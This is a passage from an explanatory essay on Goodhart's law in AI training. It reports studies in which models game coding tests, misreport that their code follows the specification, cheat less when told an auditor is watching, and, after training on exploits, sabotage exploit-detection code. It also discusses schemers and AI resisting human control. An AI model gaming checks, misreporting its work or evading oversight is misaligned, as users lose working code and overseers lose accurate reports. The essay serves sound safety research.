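| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, even though they all come from the same runs of the same model. Counting an exploit as a failure ignores that the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success treats finding a flaw in a test as equivalent to days or weeks of skilled work. Excluding these attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

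METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. The highest figure therefore probably reflects the proxy's weaknesses more than the model's skill.

### Knowing what the designer meant

Knowledge can also make search safer. A blind search can't favor a real solution over an exploit with the same score, because it uses only the score to compare them. METR points out that older systems which gamed their scores, such as a boat-racing game AI, had no general knowledge of how people meant the game to be played. A modern language model often understands very well what its users want and could choose to do that instead of gaming the score.

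However, a model that can identify an exploit as contrary to the user's intention may still plan it. After o3 had planned one of its exploits, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it consistently judged its exploits acceptable. METR also added four different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned exploits in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned exploits in 14 of 20 runs, though METR thought it could probably recognize the scenario as contrived.

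Instructions had much larger effects in some of the *ImpossibleBench* experiments. The looser prompts in the table included instructions to follow the specification and not modify the tests. The strict prompt added instructions for models to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to fit their code to that test.

| Model | Tasks | Cheating with a looser prompt | Cheating with the strict prompt |
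|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Short programs | 92% | 1% |
| o3 | Short programs | Over 85% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | Large projects | 66% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Large projects | 55% | 50% |

The same kind of instruction that nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short programs had little effect on large projects. When Zhong and colleagues instead let models end the task by flagging it for a human, the cheating rate on these projects fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

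A prohibition leaves a model with no approved way to finish an impossible task, whereas an option to flag the task gives it one. That may partly explain why METR's instructions achieved so little, but METR's task was not impossible, so the two results are not directly comparable. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reports mixed evidence. Giving models a way out of impossible tasks greatly reduced exploits by models from OpenAI and xAI, but it did not change the number of exploits by other models or slightly increased it. Instructions that prohibited the specific exploit in each setting reduced exploits by nearly every model but did not eliminate them. The paper notes that developers could rarely write such specific instructions in practice, because nobody knows all the possible exploits in advance.

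*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) reports the most complete effect. Ozer and Nti wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told the models to follow the specification and not to edit the tests, but also said that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. Each model made 120 attempts.

| Model | Attempts with cheating | Cheating attempts in which it clearly explained the conflict |
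|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 23 of 78 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 30 of 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 70 of 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 19 of 103 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0 of 120 |

The models identified the conflict in their reasoning in 97% of these cases, so ignorance can't explain the cheating. The two Claude models had the same information and reported the faulty test to the user in 238 of their 240 attempts.

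Ozer and Nti then added one sentence telling the models that the specification took priority over a contradictory test and that they could leave the test failing and explain why. None of the seven models cheated in the 280 attempts that followed, 200 of which were by the five models that had cheated before. The tasks were simple, and the researchers added this condition after seeing the earlier results. Still, the size of the change suggests that much of the cheating was a choice between conflicting instructions. *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark, also found exploits far more common on ambiguous problems, though it had only nine such problems.

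Ambiguity doesn't explain what the models told their users. Kimi K3 usually explained what it had done and asked for the test to be corrected. Gemini 3.6 Flash never explained the conflict clearly, and in 64 of its 120 reports it stated or implied that its code followed the specification.

### Separating ability from tendency

A rise in exploits can mean that a system has become better at finding them or more inclined to use them. Suppose one model can find an exploit on 25% of tasks and uses it 80% of the time, while another can find one on every task and uses it 20% of the time. Both have an exploit rate of 20%. If better knowledge of scorers let the first model find an exploit on every task, its rate would rise to 80%. The same knowledge would leave the second model's rate at 20%, because it could already find an exploit on every task.

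One way to tell these apart is to change one factor and hold the other fixed. A prompt that lowers GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% leaves the model and the tests unchanged, so it almost certainly changes the model's tendency to cheat. Hiding the tests removes the opportunity to cheat, so the resulting fall in cheating isn't evidence of a weaker tendency. A developer could also measure ability directly by asking the model to find as many exploits as it can, then compare the result with its behavior under ordinary instructions.

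To measure models' tendency to use exploits, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings in which the exploit requires little skill. In one, a customer service agent can improve its ratings by sending the feedback link only to satisfied customers. The researchers compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The training raised the exploit rate by between 32% and 170%, with an average increase of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Ability still varied somewhat, because before the training some models did not get far enough to be able to use an exploit.

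The same study varied how hard a model searched, without changing what it had learned, by raising or lowering its reasoning effort. All six models tested this way exploited the settings more often at high effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning led to fewer exploits. Longer reasoning gives a model more time both to find an exploit and to decide against using it.

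Comparisons between different models are harder to interpret. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 86% and 89% of tasks without using any exploits, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero had an exploit rate of 13.9%. A model can therefore be good at the tasks without having a high exploit rate. But a model that can solve a task honestly has less need for an exploit. Suppose an older model solves 60% of tasks honestly and exploits half of the rest, while a newer one solves 90% honestly and exploits all of the rest. The exploit rate falls from 20% to 10%, even though the newer model exploits every task it can't solve honestly. *EvilGenie* found that exploits generally became rarer as models solved more problems, but couldn't rule out that the exploits had moved to harder tasks.

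Impossible tasks avoid this problem because no model can solve them honestly. On the large projects in *ImpossibleBench*, more capable models generally cheated more, though newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that violations on five benchmarks for software and other agents generally increased with successive releases, then fell with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The paper treats these rates as descriptive because they also depend on how many opportunities for exploits each task offers.

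Asking a model about its tendencies is a poor substitute for testing them. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 workplace dilemmas that Ozer and Nti described to it, then cheated in 86% of its coding attempts. Telling the models that a human auditor would review every file change reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate from 97% to 75% and Kimi K3's from 57 of 60 attempts to 26 of 60. This had no clear effect on DeepSeek or Qwen, and Gemini cheated every time either way.

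A model that cheats less when it expects a review may cheat more in ordinary use than in tests. METR therefore wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehavior, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The test results would look the same whether models had become better at hiding exploits or less likely to use them.

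## Training selects a policy, and the policy may also optimize

Two models with the same test results can behave very differently when conditions change. Training doesn't select between them, because gradient descent adjusts a policy's parameters according to how well its outputs score, whatever computation produced them.

Optimization pressure can act in two places. During training, gradient descent adjusts the parameters toward higher proxy scores. After training, the parameters stay fixed, but the policy may still compare options and choose one each time it runs. This inner search can apply new pressure in situations that did not occur in training.

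### Equal scores, different policies

Suppose a company trains cleaning robots. The true goal is a clean floor, and the proxy is the reading from a dust sensor on the wall. Each training room has ten patches of dirt. A robot's score is 10, minus the number of patches the sensor registers, minus 0.1 for each minute of work.

One robot follows a memorized route. A second steers by feedback, driving to the nearest dirt it can see until the sensor reads zero. A third predicts the results of many possible plans and carries out the one it ranks highest. One version of this planner ranks plans by their predicted score, and another ranks them by how clean it predicts the floor will be. In training, every robot cleans all ten patches in ten minutes and scores 9.

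The company then installs the robots in rooms with a fan beside the sensor, which none of the training rooms had. When the fan runs, it blows dust away from the sensor, and the reading drops to zero no matter how dirty the floor is. The table shows how many patches each robot cleans.

| Policy | Training room | Furniture moved | Fan off, switch within reach | Fan already running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
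| Memorized route | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Steers by feedback | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Plans for a high score | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Plans for a clean floor | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The robot that plans for a high score turns on the fan in its first minute and scores 9.9, if its model of the world includes what fans do. It finds this exploit without further training. The feedback robot never looks for the switch, but it stops working immediately if a visitor has left the fan on. The robot with the memorized route ignores the fan, but it gets blocked if someone moves the sofa into its path.

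Any measure of pressure based on training scores gives the same value for all of these robots. To predict a robot's results, the company would need to know both whether it plans and how it ranks its plans, because one planner has the best results in the table and the other has the worst.

### Why training might produce a searcher

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, would count only the two planning robots as optimizers, because only they carry out an inner search. The paper's term for such a trained model is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective that guides its search is its mesa-objective. (*Mesa* is Greek for "below", as the opposite of *meta*.)

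The mesa-objective can differ from the proxy, just as the proxy can differ from what the designer wants. In the paper's example, an agent is trained to reach the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. The agent gets the same reward whether it has learned to reach doors or to reach red things. If later mazes have blue doors and other objects that are red, an agent that learned to reach red things will skillfully navigate to those objects instead of the door.

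Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain when training would favor inner search. An environment has N kinds of situation, and each requires a completely different policy. Training supplies P bits of optimization in total. Producing a policy that can do x bits of search in each situation uses up f(x) of them, and the rest are spread evenly over the N situations. Each situation then receives

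(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. Suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of search ability costs 50 bits of training, so x can be at most 20. With ten kinds of situation, a policy that never searches gets 100 bits in each, while one with the maximum amount of search gets 20. With 1,000 kinds of situation, the policy without search gets only 1 bit in each, and the searcher still gets 20.

The paper acknowledges that the model rests on many questionable assumptions. One is that training supplies bits roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, but step count is a poor measure of optimization when methods or problems differ. The general point is still plausible, because training has to prepare habits for every situation in advance, whereas a searcher only has to work out what to do in its current situation.

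Other pressures also affect whether the trained policy optimizes. Instructions for solving any maze can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze, so training that favors simple policies might produce a general maze solver from a single maze. A penalty on running time favors ready-made responses over search. Gradient descent may also never reach a search algorithm if a partial one doesn't improve the score.

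### Steering without search

Demski questioned leaving control out of this discussion. He argued in *Selection vs Control* that a trained system might steer powerfully toward a bad outcome without any inner search. Such a system would not plan a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well only until it can get away with behaving badly, but it could still be severely misaligned.

In a 2020 follow-up, Demski used "mesa-control" for any strategy that effectively steers toward the wrong objective, including thermostat-like rules and memorized interventions. He also gave the usual reason for worrying less about controllers that don't search, which is that a network seems unlikely to memorize good strategies for an objective it was never trained on.

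The feedback robot's rule is to keep cleaning until the sensor reads zero. This worked perfectly in training and fails once a fan is running, though the robot has memorized no strategy for leaving floors dirty. A spacecraft that has only landed on red pads could similarly learn to adjust its thrusters by the position of red ground. Demski's *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* adds that a policy without search particularly needs a goal that simplifies the problem instead of restating it, which makes the goal even less likely to match the one in training. For example, a zero reading is easier to check for than a clean floor.

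Richard Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (2026) questions whether intelligent agents score outcomes at all, and suggests that a goal may be more like a model of how the world should be. An architect with a great cathedral in mind keeps working toward that ideal, but may be unable to say how far a given building falls short of it. A rocket locked on a target doesn't calculate how bad each possible miss would be.

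Ngo suggests that selection can look like the outer loop and control the inner one, as when a musician chooses a piece and then controls the performance, but that the choice itself may serve another controller, which keeps people's lives consistent with their self-image. One reader objected that choosing a career is already control in Demski's sense, because a student can live out only one.

Another reader described the decision transformer, a working system without a utility function. It learns to predict the actions in recorded games, and it plays by taking the action it would predict for a player who goes on to win. This works reasonably well, although the system doesn't reliably pick the action most likely to win.

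If trained policies work like this, some Goodhart arguments apply less directly to them, because a policy that doesn't rank every possible outcome has no highest-ranked outcome to push toward. It can still steer toward a mistaken ideal, as the feedback robot does. Ngo calls his idea "fairly inchoate", so it is better to treat it as a possible alternative than as a finding about trained models.

### Does the reward become the goal?

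Alex Turner argued in 2022 that a trained policy does not, by default, aim for reward. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose an agent in a maze turns right when the exit is on the right, and then receives a reward. The update strengthens a computation that distinguishes exits from walls. The agent doesn't have to represent the number in the computer's memory that records its reward, so Turner saw no reason to expect the update to make the agent want that number to be high.

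He compared this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but did not make that their main aim. "Training selects for X" therefore doesn't imply that the trained system pursues X.

Paul Christiano agreed that policies learned by reinforcement learning probably don't purely optimize anything. But he thought that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to earn reward will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task. Gradient descent is imperfect, but a policy's higher score is a strong initial reason to expect training to find it. He saw no specific reason why training should fail in this case.

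Turner replied that agents influence what they are trained on. Suppose an agent has learned to seek raspberries, each worth a reward of 1, and understands how training changes it. It might avoid a maze containing a blueberry worth 100, because getting the blueberry would train it to seek blueberries and collect fewer raspberries. Another commenter found this combination of abilities bizarre, arguing that an agent that can predict how a reward would change it can also predict the reward, and that existing planning agents would go for the blueberry.

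Much of the disagreement depends on how often the proxy and the task favor different behavior during training. Suppose one policy aims for reward, another aims to do the task, and each training step raises the log-odds of the more successful policy by the difference in their average rewards. If both always earn the same, training never favors either. But if an exploit earns 1 in the 1% of episodes where an honest attempt earns 0, and both policies earn 1 in all the others, the reward-seeker gains 0.01 per step. After 1,000 steps, its odds relative to the other policy are about 22,000 times as high as at the start. If thinking about reward takes extra time and the developer deducts 0.02 per episode for it, the policy that aims to do the task gains 0.01 per step instead, and its odds grow by the same factor.

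In late 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research published the behavioral selection model, which turns this kind of reasoning into a method. The model treats an AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, each of which gains influence when training reinforces it for the behavior it causes. To predict an AI's motivations, one asks which motivations would produce the behavior that training favors.

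Training could select AIs with very different motivations. An AI could pursue reward itself, or something else that leads to its being selected. It could be a schemer, which wants influence after training and behaves well in order to be deployed. Or it could have a mix of drives that together score well, even though none of them is about reward. The robot with the memorized route is an extreme case of this last kind.

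The model is useful because it is consistent with both Turner's and Christiano's arguments. Selection rules out motivations that lead to low scores, as Christiano's argument requires, but it doesn't favor any one of those that lead to the same behavior in training. Which of these the network ends up with depends on other things, such as which are simplest for it to represent and which it already had before reinforcement learning began.

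### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge described the difference between planning and habit in *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization* (2022) and a revised version, *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*. A direct optimizer works out the best response to each new situation, as a chess program does when it searches possible moves. An amortized optimizer has learned a mapping from situations to good responses and applies it. Learning the mapping takes a lot of computation, but that computation is spread over many uses, each of which takes little more.

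On this account, policy gradient training produces amortized policies. Reward is used to update the policy during training, and the finished policy generalizes from behavior that earned reward without trying to maximize reward. Many systems combine learned policies with search. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, used learned estimates to decide which moves its search should examine.

Millidge expected direct optimizers and amortized policies to fail differently. With enough computing power, a direct optimizer can do things that look nothing like its earlier behavior. An amortized policy mostly stays close to what it learned, so if its training data makes unsafe behavior improbable, more computing power should make it imitate that data more accurately. The main risk is then that it generalizes badly.

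Readers raised two good objections. First, a developer who does reinforcement learning will probably use extra compute to gather more experience, and the policy will learn any exploits that this experience contains. Second, describing a system as a model of a probability distribution doesn't make it benign, because that description fits any system.

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning can both optimize against the same reward model. Best-of-n searches each time somebody asks a question, while reinforcement learning amortizes the search by doing it during training, so the policy needs only one attempt. Gao and colleagues found that both methods eventually overoptimize, though along different curves. An amortized policy is therefore still subject to Goodhart's law. Its exploits are mostly ones that training has already reinforced, or habits that carry over from them.

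An amortized policy can also contain a direct optimizer. Millidge thought this would be difficult within a single forward pass (one run of a network from input to output), because the pass has a fixed length and search usually requires repetition. It would be easier across many passes. A language model writes one token per pass and reads its earlier tokens each time, so it can use its own text as working memory.

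### Evidence of inner search

Behavior alone is poor evidence of inner search. An agent trained on slot-machine problems learns to try each machine and then stick with the best one, which looks like learning or search. But one researcher pointed out that a good policy for this problem simply has to respond to what it observes, just as an agent playing Pong has to watch the ball. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues more broadly that describing a system as goal-directed shows only how well a formal model of an agent fits it. Researchers have therefore looked inside networks for evidence of search.

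In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, without the conventional search that the full program adds. The network suggests a move in a single forward pass. They gave it puzzles that it could solve but a weaker network could not.

The researchers also made slightly altered versions of these puzzles and copied the network's internal activity from the altered position to the original, one square at a time. Copying the activity for the square where the player's following move should land disrupted the choice of the current move unusually strongly. The network was therefore using information about a move that would come only after the opponent's reply. A probe, a small model that reads a network's internal activity, predicted this later move with 92% accuracy.

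This is strong evidence of look-ahead in positions with one clearly best line of play. It doesn't show that the network compares many lines and keeps the best, as a search would, or that it looks ahead in quieter positions.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues found something closer to a search in an agent that played Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The agent had no built-in planner, but it had a recurrent network, which can store and revise information. Each of the network's three layers ran three times before every move.

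The researchers trained probes to read, in the agent's internal activity, the direction from which it would next enter each square of the board and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Together these directions formed a plan for the level, which the agent extended and corrected over successive rounds of computation. Editing the activity to represent a different route could make the agent follow that route. The plans appeared in training at about the same time as the agent began to solve more levels when given extra time to compute. The agent's planning resembled a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at once.

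Sokoban strongly rewards planning, and the recurrent network suits planning, so the result doesn't show that search is common in other trained systems. The experiment also provides more evidence about how the agent forms plans than about the objective it uses to judge them. It therefore doesn't settle what that objective is, which is where the two planning robots differed.

Evidence for language models is less direct. *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, by von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, proposes that transformers, the networks behind most language models, perform well because their design favors a learned optimization process within the forward pass. That process may only fit a small model to the text in the prompt, which is far from planning how to get a high score. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyming word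 before writing the line of a poem that ended with it. When they suppressed the planned word inside the model, it wrote a line with a different ending, which shows that it planned ahead, though only by a line.

Models that reason before answering can search in writing, by listing possible approaches, checking them and abandoning the bad ones. In a small informal test, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo were best at finding the highest-ranked item in a list when they could write out their reasoning. When they could not, only GPT-4-turbo had any success, and only if the instructions came before the list.

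Some researchers used to doubt that training would produce much search, because habits are quicker to run. Developers have since changed the incentives by training models to reason at length. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) reports that some models keep improving when they use far more computation on a task than they did in training. A model's inner search can therefore be much stronger in use than any its developers observed during training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found higher exploit rates in some models at high reasoning effort, which is an early sign that this matters for Goodhart's law.

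### When exploits change other behavior

Training on exploits can change a model's behavior beyond the tasks that contain them. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a pretrained model about possible exploits, through either synthetic documents or its prompt. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding environments they knew were vulnerable.

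The model learned the exploits, as expected. At about the same time, it began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing coding tasks. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When asked to work on code for detecting exploits, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts made the model behave well in conversations, but the misbehavior persisted in tasks where it acted as an agent.

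The researchers then changed the prompt during reinforcement learning to describe exploits as acceptable. The model still used exploits more than 99% of the time, but the wider misbehavior fell by 75–90%. In their explanation, the model had learned from human writing to associate cheating with other kinds of misconduct, and the permission weakened this association.

This is good evidence that proxy scores alone don't determine what a policy learns. Both versions of the training rewarded the same exploits, but the resulting policies behaved very differently elsewhere. That supports Turner's view that reward strengthens particular computations, because a model may arrive at the same exploit by different computations when the exploit is permitted than when it breaks a rule. It also shows that overoptimization can do harm outside the tasks where the proxy is wrong, even if the policy doesn't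 pursue reward as a goal.

The researchers deliberately made exploits easy to learn, and several of their tests were artificial, so the percentages don't estimate how often ordinary training would have this effect. Permission also didn't stop the exploits, so a customer could still receive a program that merely passes its tests.

### Does training even satisfy the proxy?

So far, the discussion has assumed that training at least produces a policy that does well on the proxy. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, attack a stronger form of this assumption, which they name the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. It holds that a trained model is the best possible solution to its training objective across all the situations it will meet. They divide its shortfall into

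optimization error + estimation error + approximation error.

Suppose the best possible image classifier mislabels 2% of new images and the best network of a given size mislabels 3%. The network of that size that best fits the training images mislabels 5%, and the one that training produces mislabels 6%. The approximation error is then 1 percentage point, due to the network's limited size. The estimation error is 2 points, due to limited data, and the optimization error is 1 point, due to imperfect training.

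The optimization error can be negative as Maier and colleagues define it, although they state that none of these errors can be. A network that stops short of the best fit to its training data may do better on new images. If early stopping produced a network that mislabels 4% of them, the optimization error would be −1 point. The total shortfall still can't be negative, and in practice it is almost never exactly zero, so their main claim holds. But they count any shortfall as failure, however small, which doesn't show how large or harmful it is.

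The paper then applies the theorems of El-Mhamdi and Hoang and of Majka and El-Mhamdi to training, treating possible trained networks as candidates selected by training score. If the gap between proxy and goal has a heavier tail than the goal, stricter selection can become harmful. The paper argues that this is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the gap can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained.

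However, many dimensions don't by themselves produce a heavy tail, because the sum of any fixed number of light-tailed errors also has a light tail. Treating training as an increasingly strict filter also leaves out how gradient descent moves through the space of networks, which can make the result better or worse than a filter would.

Maier and colleagues conclude that developers should limit optimization, by stopping training early or restricting the model's size, because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The caution is reasonable, but not knowing the breaking point also makes it hard to choose the limit. To choose it, a developer needs some information about the true goal, such as gold scores for a sample of outputs or a bound on how far the proxy can be wrong.

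The two halves of their argument are also in tension. If the highest proxy scores come from exploits, a policy that only partly satisfies the proxy may be better than one that fully satisfies it, which is why early stopping can help. Failing to satisfy the training objective is therefore not always an additional danger.

The paper's final claim is that strongly optimized agents will resist human control, since staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any goal. This can happen in two ways. Training may reinforce resistance directly, but only if resistance occurs during training and raises the score. A policy that plans could instead work out that resistance would help, including in situations training never covered. The second route requires a policy that optimizes while it runs, and the paper's account of training errors does not establish that one will arise.

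### Which Goodhart arguments need inner search

The arguments about regressional errors and heavy tails apply even if the policy doesn't optimize anything when it runs. Selection among outputs or parameters can favor errors in the proxy even if the chosen policy is a fixed table of responses. Training can also make gold scores rise and then fall, or make exploits common by reinforcing them, whether or not the policy itself optimizes. Showing that a model has no goals therefore doesn't rule out these problems.

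Failures of feedback require a policy that responds to its surroundings, but the policy doesn't need to search. For example, the robot that stops work when the fan is running can produce such a failure without searching.

Inner search matters for the claim that a policy will reliably find exploits its training did not prepare it for, or find new exploits as fast as the designer removes old ones. It also matters for the claim that more computing power at runtime will make a proxy fail even if the weights stay the same. A policy must be able to plan if it behaves well in tests as part of a plan to act differently later. But a policy can also learn to behave differently in tests because training rewarded the difference.

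A coding model that has often edited tests in training may edit them in a new project out of habit, without comparing alternatives, so an exploit in an unfamiliar setting does not prove inner search. Changing what an action leads to is a better test. If the company disconnects the fan and the robots can detect this, a robot that plans for a high score will stop pressing the switch and start cleaning. A robot that has learned only the habit will keep pressing the switch until further training changes the habit.
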